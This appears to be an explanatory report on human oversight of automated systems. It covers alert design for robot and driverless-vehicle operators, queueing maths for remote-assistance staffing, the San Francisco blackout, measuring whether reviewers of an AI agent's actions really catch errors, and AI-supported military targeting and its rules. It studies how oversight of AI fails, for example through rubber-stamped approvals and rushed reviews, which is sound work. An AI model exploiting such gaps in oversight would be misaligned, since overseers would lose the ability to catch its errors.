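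### What draws the eye without an alert

Designers also need to know what operators look at when nothing guides them. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, recorded the gaze of 12 inexperienced people who watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots working in a kitchen, living room or hallway. Each robot had three camera views. The researchers then calculated an attraction score for each activity:

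attraction score = share of gaze shifts to the other robot that arrive during the activity ÷ share of time the activity takes up.

If a robot spends 10% of its time gripping and 20% of attention shifts occur during that time, gripping scores 2. Precise movements of the gripper and arm scored above 1, meaning that attention shifted more often during them than their share of the time would predict. Driving and standing idle scored below 1.

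Operators may lose interest in a robot that is standing still, which is a problem for supervision because the robot may be stuck. One participant described getting bored when a robot became stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something. An interface should therefore not rely on operators to notice a stalled robot, and an alert for "no progress in 20 seconds" could be more useful than one for a busy gripper that people are already watching.

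People agreed only modestly about which actions drew their attention, though those who watched the same type of scene agreed more. Zhou and colleagues propose using such differences to adapt displays or robot behaviour to each operator, but they did not test this or any alerts. Participants had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked. The scores measure where people looked rather than where they should have looked, so a display that followed an operator's habits could reinforce their blind spots.

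### How sure is the software?

An operator who knows how reliable a marker is can decide how much time to spend looking elsewhere. If strong and weak evidence have the same marker, people may treat them alike, as they did with the predicted bottlenecks in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

A general warning is the simplest form of uncertainty display. *Framing the fallibility* found that presenting the software as fallible helped people detect cancer. But a warning may not be enough, because participants in the luggage experiment did worse with the aid even though they knew it could miss weapons and raise false alarms.

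A single reliability figure can also mislead. The luggage aid was right 85% of the time overall, but its red frames deserved less trust than its green ones. In each block of 60 bags, it put red frames on 29 of the 30 bags with weapons and on eight of the 30 safe bags. A red frame was therefore right 29 times out of 37 (78%), and a green one 22 times out of 23 (96%).

These figures depend on how common weapons are. If only one bag in 1,000 contained a weapon, the same aid would still show a red frame for more than a quarter of the safe bags, and fewer than one red frame in 250 would be correct. An airport screen that showed the laboratory figure of "78% sure" would be badly wrong. Designers should calculate confidence from the conditions in which people will use the system, and recalculate it when those conditions change.

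Extra detail takes the operator time to read. Reading 12 percentages for 12 objects would use up the six seconds in the drone example, and an operator with so little time has no reason to treat 62% differently from 67%. The operator can read two or three levels at a glance, such as a solid outline for "probable" and a dashed one for "possible". Exact figures are more useful when people have minutes to compare several options.

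Showing the reason for low confidence often helps more than showing a percentage. An operator who sees "Possible ambulance: roof hidden by tree" knows to try moving the camera, which "ambulance: 55%" doesn't convey. Neither message helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification. High-confidence markers are the most likely to make operators stop searching early, so operators need some time to check the unmarked parts of the image even when every outline is solid.

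### One alert screen

Suppose a driverless van has stopped behind a broken-down lorry. To pass, it must use the oncoming lane, and its sensors have picked up movement beside the lorry. The van sends a remote operator a request to pass. The gap in oncoming traffic will last 20 seconds and passing takes eight, so the operator has 12 seconds to decide.

| What the operator needs to know | What the screen shows |
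|---|---|
| What changed | A box on the live video beside the lorry: "Movement" |
| How sure the software is | A dashed outline on the box: "May be a person" |
| What the van will do next | An arrow along its planned path: "Waiting for you" |
| How long remains | A bar that empties over 12 seconds: "To approve" |
| What the operator can do | Two buttons, "Pass now" and "Stay", and the default: "No answer: stay" |

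The screen contains 16 words, which the operator can read in four seconds at four words a second. If noticing the alert takes another three seconds, five of the 12 seconds available are left to look at the video and decide. Reading a 48-word explanation would take all 12 seconds. A short sound should accompany the alert in case the operator is looking at something else.

Like the drone's countdown, the bar ends at the last useful moment. If it ran for the full 20 seconds, an operator who approved at second 15 could send the van into oncoming traffic. Missing the deadline does little harm, because the van stays where it is and prompts the operator again at the next gap. The label makes this clear, so the operator has less reason to press "Pass now" in a hurry.

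The box is also dangerous because it draws attention away from the rest of the screen. While the operator works out whether there is a person beside the lorry, a motorcyclist may be coming up from behind to overtake the van. The rear camera view should therefore stay visible at full brightness, and the screen should shade the areas that the van's sensors can't see. With an eye tracker, the system could light up the frame of the rear view if the operator hasn't looked at it after a few seconds.

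Designers should test this screen with a person inside the box, with nothing inside it, and with the only danger outside it. If they looked only at average performance, the box could seem to help even if operators missed more motorcyclists than they would without it.

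## One person supervising many machines

The operator of the driverless van in the last example has 12 seconds to decide, but only if they are free when the request arrives. If the same person supervises 40 vans and needs another 15 seconds to finish helping one of them, the 12 seconds run out before they look at the new request, however good the alert screen is.

The time to intervene can also run out because nobody has noticed a problem. Porat and colleagues had five experienced military drone operators each check the health of five simulated drones by hand, comparing 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took about five minutes, so a full round would take about 25 minutes, and a fault that appeared just after a check could go unseen for most of that time. With moderate automation, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones, but only up to three when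 also managing each drone's mission and equipment.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine runs well unattended, and interaction time, which is how long each intervention takes. The basic formula comes from research on ground robots:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a drone flies for ten minutes before it needs help and each intervention takes one minute, the operator can help ten other drones while the first one flies, which gives a fan-out of 11 drones per operator.

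The estimate of 11 drones is optimistic because the operator would be busy every second, and each drone would have to need help just as the operator finished with the previous one. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the operator in the example could manage seven drones.

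Cummings and Mitchell also account for the time a drone spends waiting for a person, which has three causes:

- Reorientation: the operator has turned to the drone but still has to work out what it is doing and what went wrong.
- Queueing: the operator is busy with another drone.
- Loss of situation awareness: the operator is free but hasn't noticed that the drone needs help.

Reorientation is already part of interaction time, so the extended formula adds only the other two:

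fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing wait + lost-awareness wait) + 1.

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds in the queue and another 40 because the operator hasn't noticed it, the fan-out falls from 11 to 600/(60 + 20 + 40) + 1 = 6. The extended formula also changes which improvements look worthwhile. Halving the interaction time would raise the basic fan-out from 11 to 21, but the extended one only from 6 to about 7.7. An alert that removed the 40-second delay in noticing would raise the extended fan-out to 8.5.

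Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to the four-drone experiment described earlier. In the busier session, the waits cut predicted fan-out by between 36%, for the highly automated veto group, and 67%, depending on the kind of support people had. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Typically, someone forgot about a drone circling over its target or let one fly into a threat area.

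With only three people per group, these percentages are rough. The researchers inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so someone who sat still while deciding which drone to help would have counted as unaware. They could not measure reorientation separately, because mouse records show when an operator selects a drone but not when the operator understands its situation. The waits also come from people supervising four drones, and someone supervising eight would probably face longer queues. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit on how many drones a person could handle, not a prediction.

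### Why requests wait when the operator is often free

Queueing theory shows how quickly waits grow as an operator gets busier. Assume that requests arrive at random and one operator handles them in order. Handling times average 60 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, which means many short cases and a few long ones. If the operator is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, then

average wait = 60 s × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*),

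and the share of requests that wait longer than *t* seconds is

*ρ* × e^(−(1 − *ρ*)*t*/60).

| Operator busy | Requests per hour | Average wait | Share waiting over 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 s | 39% |
| 70% | 42 | 140 s | 60% |
| 80% | 48 | 240 s | 72% |
| 90% | 54 | 540 s | 86% |

These waits end when the operator starts on a request, so the answer comes a further minute later on average.

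An operator who is free half the time still keeps many machines waiting, because half of the requests arrive while the operator is helping another machine. With a 12-second window, about 45% of a van's requests would still be in the queue when the window closed. Waits also rise steeply as the operator nears full capacity. Going from 48 to 54 requests an hour adds an eighth to the work but more than doubles the average wait. The operator's idle time, which a manager might regard as waste, keeps waits short.

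The basic fan-out formula doesn't account for the time machines spend waiting for help while their supervisor is busy. If a van needs one minute of help after every 59 minutes of driving, its fan-out is 60. Yet even if one person supervised only 30 such vans, more than a third of requests would wait over half a minute.

### Giving advice and driving remotely

How much a wait matters for a driverless car depends on what the remote person does. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) builds on definitions from the engineering body SAE. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot handle, but the car still does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. One assistant can serve many cars in turn, while a remote driver must stay with one car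 until the manoeuvre is over.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for the truck company Aurora that its staff can only advise. If nobody answers, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla replied that its staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

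Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but not a fan-out of 43, because some vehicles are parked at any given moment and no agent has a fixed set to watch. Cars send their requests to a shared pool of agents, and each agent returns to the pool after answering one.

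In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including the agent's time to review the case. Waymo gives no exact average and no figure for the slowest replies, which matter most for a car in a live traffic lane. It also says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. In those cases the car acts before the agent can influence it, which is harmless only if the car's decision was right.

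The published figures allow a rough estimate of workload. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 rides per agent-hour. If every ride led to one request that took a minute, agents would be busy 57% of the time. Nobody outside the company can say how accurate this estimate is. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

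Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves.

A fixed legal ratio of remote operators to vehicles would be easy to enforce, but it would not account for how often the vehicles need help. An operator supervising three cars that need constant help could be busier than one supervising 40 cars that rarely need it. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though they have since relaxed the rule.

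Markey's office also criticises the delay in sending data between cars and remote staff. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters less when an agent only advises the car, because the agent needs seconds to understand the scene and the car may spend minutes in a queue.

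Fast answers can also be wrong. Markey's office describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe advice, but this one didn't. There is no evidence that the agent was rushed, but Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and agents have a reason to hurry when the queue grows.

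### When every car asks at once

The queue calculation assumes that requests arrive independently, but a single event can trigger many at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog that delayed responses and added to the congestion.

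The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

Ordinary staffing could not have coped. If 1,500 cars requested help at once and each of 70 agents handled one car per minute, the last cars would wait about 21 minutes. Cutting that wait to one minute would take about 750 agents, nearly all of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

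According to Fortune (2025), the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman saw the stalled cars as an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The queue supports his view, since a confirmation check that is sensible for one car can stop a whole fleet when every car needs it at once. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on fan-out, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

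Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. People therefore check fewer decisions, which shortens the queue. The company had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early deployment, so the change trades some human control for speed. That may well be a good trade if the cars were nearly always right, but Waymo has not published how often agents told a car to wait.

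### Ranking the requests

When the queue is long, the order in which requests are handled matters. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems. Researchers are also trying to automate the ranking.

In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that receives a compact description of each car's surroundings and planned path. It writes a short explanation for the operator and scores the urgency of intervening from 0 to 10. A safe and efficient plan should score 0, a safe but inefficient one 5, and an immediate danger 10. Because the system scores cars whether or not they have asked for help, it could also reduce the waits caused by lost awareness.

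In a test on recorded driving scenes, some with deliberately flawed plans, the system scored 12.12% of cases wrongly, compared with 15.14% for a general-purpose model. Peng and colleagues counted any score below the human-checked label as wrong but allowed scores up to two points above it, because missing an urgent case is usually worse than giving an operator extra work. The overall error rate doesn't show how many mistakes were dangerous underestimates. No operators took part, so the test also can't show whether the scores would help them respond sooner.

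Extending the queue example shows the harm a wrong rank can do. In the extended version, the operator is busy 80% of the time and a fifth of the requests are urgent. The operator always takes urgent requests first, but only after finishing the current request.

| | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Any request, without ranking | 240 s |
| Urgent request, ranked correctly | 57 s |
| Ordinary request | 286 s |
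| Urgent request, ranked as ordinary | 286 s |

Ranking helps urgent cars a great deal, but an urgent car ranked too low waits longer than it would without ranking. At 48 requests an hour, about ten are urgent. If the software ranked one in ten of those too low, roughly one urgent car an hour would wait nearly five minutes.

Overrating requests does harm too. If the software also marked half of the ordinary requests as urgent, the average wait for truly urgent ones would rise from 57 to 92 seconds. A designer can limit both problems by raising a request's rank as it waits and letting the car update its request when the situation changes.

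Scoring each car in isolation can also rank the cars in the wrong order. According to a comment published by Stanford CIS during the blackout, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require freeing particular cars first. A car with an empty cabin and no hazard nearby would get a low score, even if it was blocking five other cars and an ambulance.

### Shortening the wait

The same model can compare several remedies. Each row changes one thing about the operator who receives 48 requests an hour and is busy 80% of the time.

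| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 240 s |
| Every request takes exactly 60 seconds | 120 s |
| Requests arrive exactly 75 seconds apart | 102 s |
| The vans send 30 requests an hour | 60 s |
| A second operator takes half of the vans | 40 s |
| Two operators share one queue | 11 s |

Adding an operator reduces waiting the most, especially if operators share a queue. If each operator has their own vans, one may sit idle while another's vans wait. Larger pools are even more efficient. When ten operators share a queue and are each busy 80% of the time, requests wait about 12 seconds on average, compared with 240 seconds if each operator works alone. But the operator who takes a request may never have seen that van before, so they may need longer to understand its situation.

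A long request delays every request behind it, so making them all take the same time halves the wait. A company can get part of this benefit by sending long requests to a separate team. At Waymo, for example, senior agents handle collisions and calls from the police, while others answer short questions.

A company can create spare capacity by running fewer machines as well as by adding staff. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are. When they are overloaded, it reduces the number of available robotaxis, calls in more staff or moves work to another centre. This suits a busy evening better than a sudden blackout, because the cars already on the road will keep sending requests for help.

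Staggering works when the company controls the timing. A drone operator can launch aircraft a few minutes apart so that they don't all reach their targets together. Waymo used a form of staggering late in the blackout, after the queue had already formed, when it told its cars to park and then brought them back to its depots in waves.

Teams can help when the work is too varied for one person. In experiments by Porat and colleagues, a team generally did better than one operator with the same number of machines. One operator did better when tasks were similar or the areas to watch overlapped, because a team then had to spend time coordinating.

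Where team members sit and whether they share a display can also affect how quickly they finish a task. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) had eight pairs of people steer a drone and a ground robot through a simulated nuclear accident. Pairs who sat together and shared a display finished in 293 seconds on average. They took 352 seconds when they shared a display but sat apart, and 385 when they sat together with separate displays. The study didn't test single operators, so it can't show when to use a team instead of one person.

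All of these measures shorten the wait, but none can guarantee an answer within 12 seconds when hundreds of machines request help at once. If a machine can wait safely, a late answer only delays it. Safe waiting is therefore the most dependable way to handle rare surges, provided that the stopped machines don't endanger others the way they did in San Francisco. Companies should test safe stops with hundreds of cars on the same streets and no operator free to answer.

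## Measuring the trade between speed and human control

A company can easily count how many requests its remote operators answer and how quickly, but it has much more difficulty measuring how often they would stop a wrong action, which is the main reason to employ them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much control the company gives up when it shortens a response window or assigns more machines to each operator.

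### Why a logged approval proves little

Suppose a log records that an officer approved a drone strike at 14:03:22. The entry would be the same whether the officer compared two images and called a colleague first or clicked without looking. A longer record doesn't help much, because five hundred approvals without a rejection could mean that the software made no mistakes or that the officer never checked.

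Logs are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. An officer who approved 40 targets in 40 seconds can't have examined the images. If the same approvals took an hour, the officer may have studied each target or spent most of the hour doing something else.

An approval can also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they did, the log would still show an approval, although nobody had checked what each drone was about to hit.

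In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue that an approval step people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". They followed eight tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, and a log could confirm that they did. But their comments led to only one update of the assistant, and they remained unsure whether their work made a difference. Reporting a mistake doesn't prevent harm if nothing changes, so a count of reported mistakes can also overstate control.

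### Four measures and how they mislead

The most direct measure is the catch rate, the share of errors that the reviewer stops, but it is seldom known in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Testers can instead insert wrong proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewer stops. A safeguard blocks any inserted proposal that the reviewer approves. Airports have used this method for years. Software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows the screeners whether they spotted them.

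The result will be too high if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. A tester might label an obvious hospital as a barracks, while the software confuses two similar trucks. Planting too many errors can also raise the result. If a machine makes ten errors a day and testers plant another ten, the reviewer may become more alert than usual. It is better to plant only a few errors and model them on mistakes the machine has made, including some that people missed.

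With so few planted errors, measuring the catch rate reliably takes time. If a reviewer stops 14 out of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. If they stop 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. At five planted errors a day, reaching 200 takes 40 working days. A test that long also picks up approval fatigue, which a single-afternoon test would miss.

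A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so testers also need to measure the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. This measure has the opposite weakness, because a reviewer who approves everything gets a perfect score of zero. Someone must also determine afterwards which actions were correct, but if an officer cancels a strike, nobody may ever learn whether the target was genuine.

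The share of requests answered in time shows whether queues are too long or windows too short. Operators can raise this share by clicking faster, so a company that rewards them for it may lower the catch rate. The effect of a late answer also depends on the mode. Suppose a machine proposes 100 wrong actions, and the operator answers 80 of them in time and rejects 56. In veto mode, 44 wrong actions go ahead, because the operator approved 24 and didn't answer 20 in time. In approval mode, only the 24 approved actions go ahead. The operator's judgement caught 56 in both modes, and approval mode also held up every correct action that went unanswered.

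Time spent on evidence is how long the reviewer keeps the relevant images or records open or, with an eye tracker, how long they look at them. Two seconds on a complicated image is a warning sign, but a minute is less informative because the reviewer may have left the image open while answering an email. An expert may also need less time than a novice to see the same thing.

Four invented reviewers show why it takes several measures to tell them apart.

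| Reviewer | Catch rate | Correct actions stopped | Answered in time | Typical time on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything at once | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 s |
| Rejects everything at once | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 s |
| Opens the evidence, reads email, approves | 0% | 0% | 100% | 45 s |
| Checks, but sometimes runs out of time | 60% | 3% | 85% | 45 s |

Only the last reviewer does useful work, and a manager who looked at response times alone would rate that person worst.

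### One reviewer's day

A manager who knows the catch rate for each review time can work out how many more errors get through when reviews are faster. As an invented example, suppose one person reviews a software agent's actions for eight hours (28,800 seconds) a day, and the agent gets 2% of its actions wrong. The reviewer catches 70% of the errors with 60 seconds per action and 30% with 10 seconds.

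| Actions the agent takes | What the reviewer checks | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | All of them, 60 s each | 9.6 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 2,880 | All of them, 10 s each | 57.6 | 17.3 | 40.3 |
| 2,880 | 480 chosen at random, 60 s each | 57.6 | 6.7 | 50.9 |
| 2,880 | The riskiest 480, which contain 43% of the errors, 60 s each | 57.6 | 17.3 | 40.3 |
| 2,880 | The riskiest 480, which contain 80% of the errors, 60 s each | 57.6 | 32.3 | 25.3 |

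Speeding up the agent from 480 actions a day to 2,880 raises the number of uncaught errors from about 3 a day to about 40. The agent makes six times as many errors because it does six times as much, and the hurried reviewer misses 70% of them instead of 30%. Yet the reviewer catches 17 errors a day instead of 7, so a manager who counted only the errors caught would think oversight had improved.

Hiring five more reviewers would restore the full minute for every action, but about 17 errors would still get through. Those errors may be acceptable if they are easy to fix and the extra 2,400 actions are valuable.

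The alternative is to let most actions through and examine the riskiest 480 properly. If those contain a share *s* of the errors, the reviewer catches 0.7 × *s* of all errors, compared with 0.3 when they glance at everything. Reviewing only the riskiest actions is therefore better if

*s* > 0.3/0.7 ≈ 43%.

A random sixth of the actions would contain about 17% of the errors. To reach 43%, the ranking software has to pick actions that are wrong about 5% of the time, leaving the rest wrong about 1.4% of the time. It might manage this if the agent's mistakes cluster in recognisable situations, such as deleting files it did not create. It will do badly if the agent is confidently wrong in cases that look routine.

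The threshold also depends on the assumptions. Errors in risky cases may be harder to see, and if the reviewer caught only half of them, the riskiest 480 cases would have to contain 60% of all errors. Where some errors do far more harm than others, the share of total harm matters more than the share of errors. For example, a filter that catches the one deleted customer database is useful even if it misses 30 misspelt file names.

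Nobody reviews the other 2,400 actions, so nobody would notice if the ranking got worse. The reviewer could use 40 of the 480 places for actions drawn at random from those 2,400. At the error rates above, the reviewer would find roughly eight errors in that sample over a month of working days, enough to reveal a serious change in the filter but not a small one.

The calculation leaves out correct actions that the reviewer stops by mistake. If a hurried reviewer stopped 5% of correct actions, they would block about 141 of them a day while catching 17 wrong ones.

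### AI-supported targeting in 2026

Military targeting is the most contested example of this trade. Armed forces use AI to search images and other data for possible targets, rank them and suggest weapons, while people decide whether to attack. The best-known American system is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. US forces used it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

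In a written statement to Congress in May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited Maven and a second data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also said that synchronising targeting across the region now takes hours instead of weeks. He didn't explain which steps either timeline covers or say how long a person spends reviewing a target. He was arguing for expanding the programme, so he had reason to pick impressive figures.

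The number of strikes isn't enough to work out how long each review took, because Stanley doesn't give the number of reviewers and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. The campaign began 75 days before the hearing, so 13,000 targets means at least 173 a day on average. One officer reviewing all of them in eight-hour days would have had less than three minutes for each, while a hundred officers sharing them out would have had more than four and a half hours for each.

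Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that Maven was reportedly used with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets in Iran and help select munitions. It also notes that some critics blamed targeting errors and civilian casualties on over-reliance on AI. To confirm this for a particular strike, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what evidence the reviewer saw and how long they had to assess it.

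A congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 dealt with the same concern. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research organisations and a university, but none from the Pentagon. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The experiments on automation bias support this as a general warning, but they cannot show how officers reviewed targets in Iran.

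Oliverio's article links to earlier coverage of a deadly strike on a school in Iran. The strike has become part of the debate about AI targeting. It took place during a campaign that used AI, but that alone does not establish that software selected the school or that a reviewer was rushed.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars on 18 November 2026, reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after US forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it. This is a reason to doubt any claim that early military AI made strikes safer, but it does not establish that AI caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so outsiders can't compare them with the rest. The US government had also loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have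 increased civilian harm on its own.

Shabibi also describes one strike in which the software's role is clearer. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. According to a book by Katrina Manson that Shabibi cites, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were friends on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

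If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was the judgement that the people in it were a threat. Measuring how well Maven detects vehicles would not reveal that kind of mistake. A person ordered the attack, although Shabibi calls it "AI-powered", and the account does not include how long the commander had to decide. More time might have saved the men, or might have made no difference if nobody could find out who they were.

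### The case for speed and the case for verification

The military case for speed begins with the amount of data. Stanley describes analysts who spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, and argues that AI can search such material faster and often more accurately than an analyst alone. Tired people miss things, so a slower review is not always more careful. ARI, which wants a minimum time for lethal decisions, also accepts that AI can process more information than any human team can.

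Delay can also harm people. A mobile missile launcher may fire at a town and drive away while officers are still checking the target. If they approve the strike an hour later, the launcher may be gone and a family may have stopped their car there.

Faster software could give people more time to judge. Suppose a target will stay put for four hours and analysts take three of them to find it, which leaves one hour for verification. If software finds it in a minute, officers have almost four hours to verify it. But commanders can also use the time to attack more targets, just as the manager went from 480 actions a day to 2,880. In the statement, Stanley emphasised scale and the number of targets struck, which suggests the Pentagon values the extra volume, but didn't say how much of the saved time went into checking.

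His claim about accuracy also needs current figures. According to an article on civilian protection in Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since, so these results are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026. They are better evidence that accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change, which is when a reviewer most needs time to check its output.

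International humanitarian law requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions.

Time pressure can come from the threat itself or from the tempo an armed force has chosen, and the two can look alike on an officer's screen. A ship's crew with ten seconds before a missile hits can do only what is possible in ten seconds. An officer may also have ten seconds to approve a strike on a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, because the software has proposed 2,000 other targets. In the second case, the armed force could give the officer more time by striking fewer targets or assigning more reviewers.

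Many cases fall between these two. Commanders often have good military reasons to attack quickly, such as surprise or the chance that a target will move, and the argument does not establish how much checking they may skip to do so. Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Time pressure alone would not justify a moratorium, because an armed force could use the software and still review each target slowly. The call depends just as much on two other objections, that militaries field these systems before testing them properly and that operators can't see when the output is unreliable.

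An armed force could test both sides' claims about what reviewers catch by giving trained officers realistic target files in a simulator. Some files would contain planted mistakes, such as a former military site that is now a school. Some officers would work at the pace of a recent campaign, and others would take as much time as they wanted. If the two groups caught about the same share of mistakes, the concern about speed would be much weaker. If the hurried group caught 30% and the other 70%, commanders would know how many more mistakes the faster pace let through. The simulator would have to include the long shifts and repeated alerts of a real campaign, or the hurried officers would do better than they would in war.

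### What the rules ask of an interface

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, most recently updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The 2023 text also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It sets no minimum review time and no catch rate.

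The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, American diplomats defended it in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgement varies with the environment. Just Security lists the time available to engage among the relevant factors. This is sensible for missile defence, but it can become circular. If a short response window reduces how much judgement is considered appropriate, a designer who shortens the window also lowers the standard the weapon has to meet. Allies use similar wording. According to the Australian Army's website The Cove, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

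The directive's scope is also unclear. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but software such as Maven recommends targets to people who may then use an ordinary missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software should count as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition. Without one, the interface requirements may not apply to the screen where an officer approves an AI-suggested target.

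The directive's wording may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary a week later with concerns about any revision that would curtail commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but does not specify how much time that takes.

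The requirement's status was in some doubt even before June. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently removed" it. But in July Just Security still described the requirement as Pentagon policy, and an order to update the directive would make little sense if the requirement had lapsed. The January memo more likely signalled a change of priorities than repealed the requirement.

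Congress has considered writing such requirements into law. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require interfaces to separate clearly what the operator must do from what the weapon will do. Operators would get timely feedback on the quality of the data behind the system's output, which would help someone with a few seconds decide whether to look more closely. The weapon would also have to record its target data and the operator's actions in enough detail for later review. These records could show how long the operator had the evidence open, but they would have the same weaknesses as any other log.

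Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific about the human overseer. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The article also says they should stay aware of automation bias, although the luggage experiment showed that awareness is a weak protection against it.

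| | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Schiff's bill | Article 14, EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The same weapons, if they use AI for targeting or related decisions | High-risk AI, such as some systems for recruitment, grading or border control |
| Main demand on the interface | Trained operators can understand it and switch functions on and off | It separates human from machine actions and shows data quality | People can understand, override and stop the system |
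| Minimum review time | None | None in its design requirements | None |
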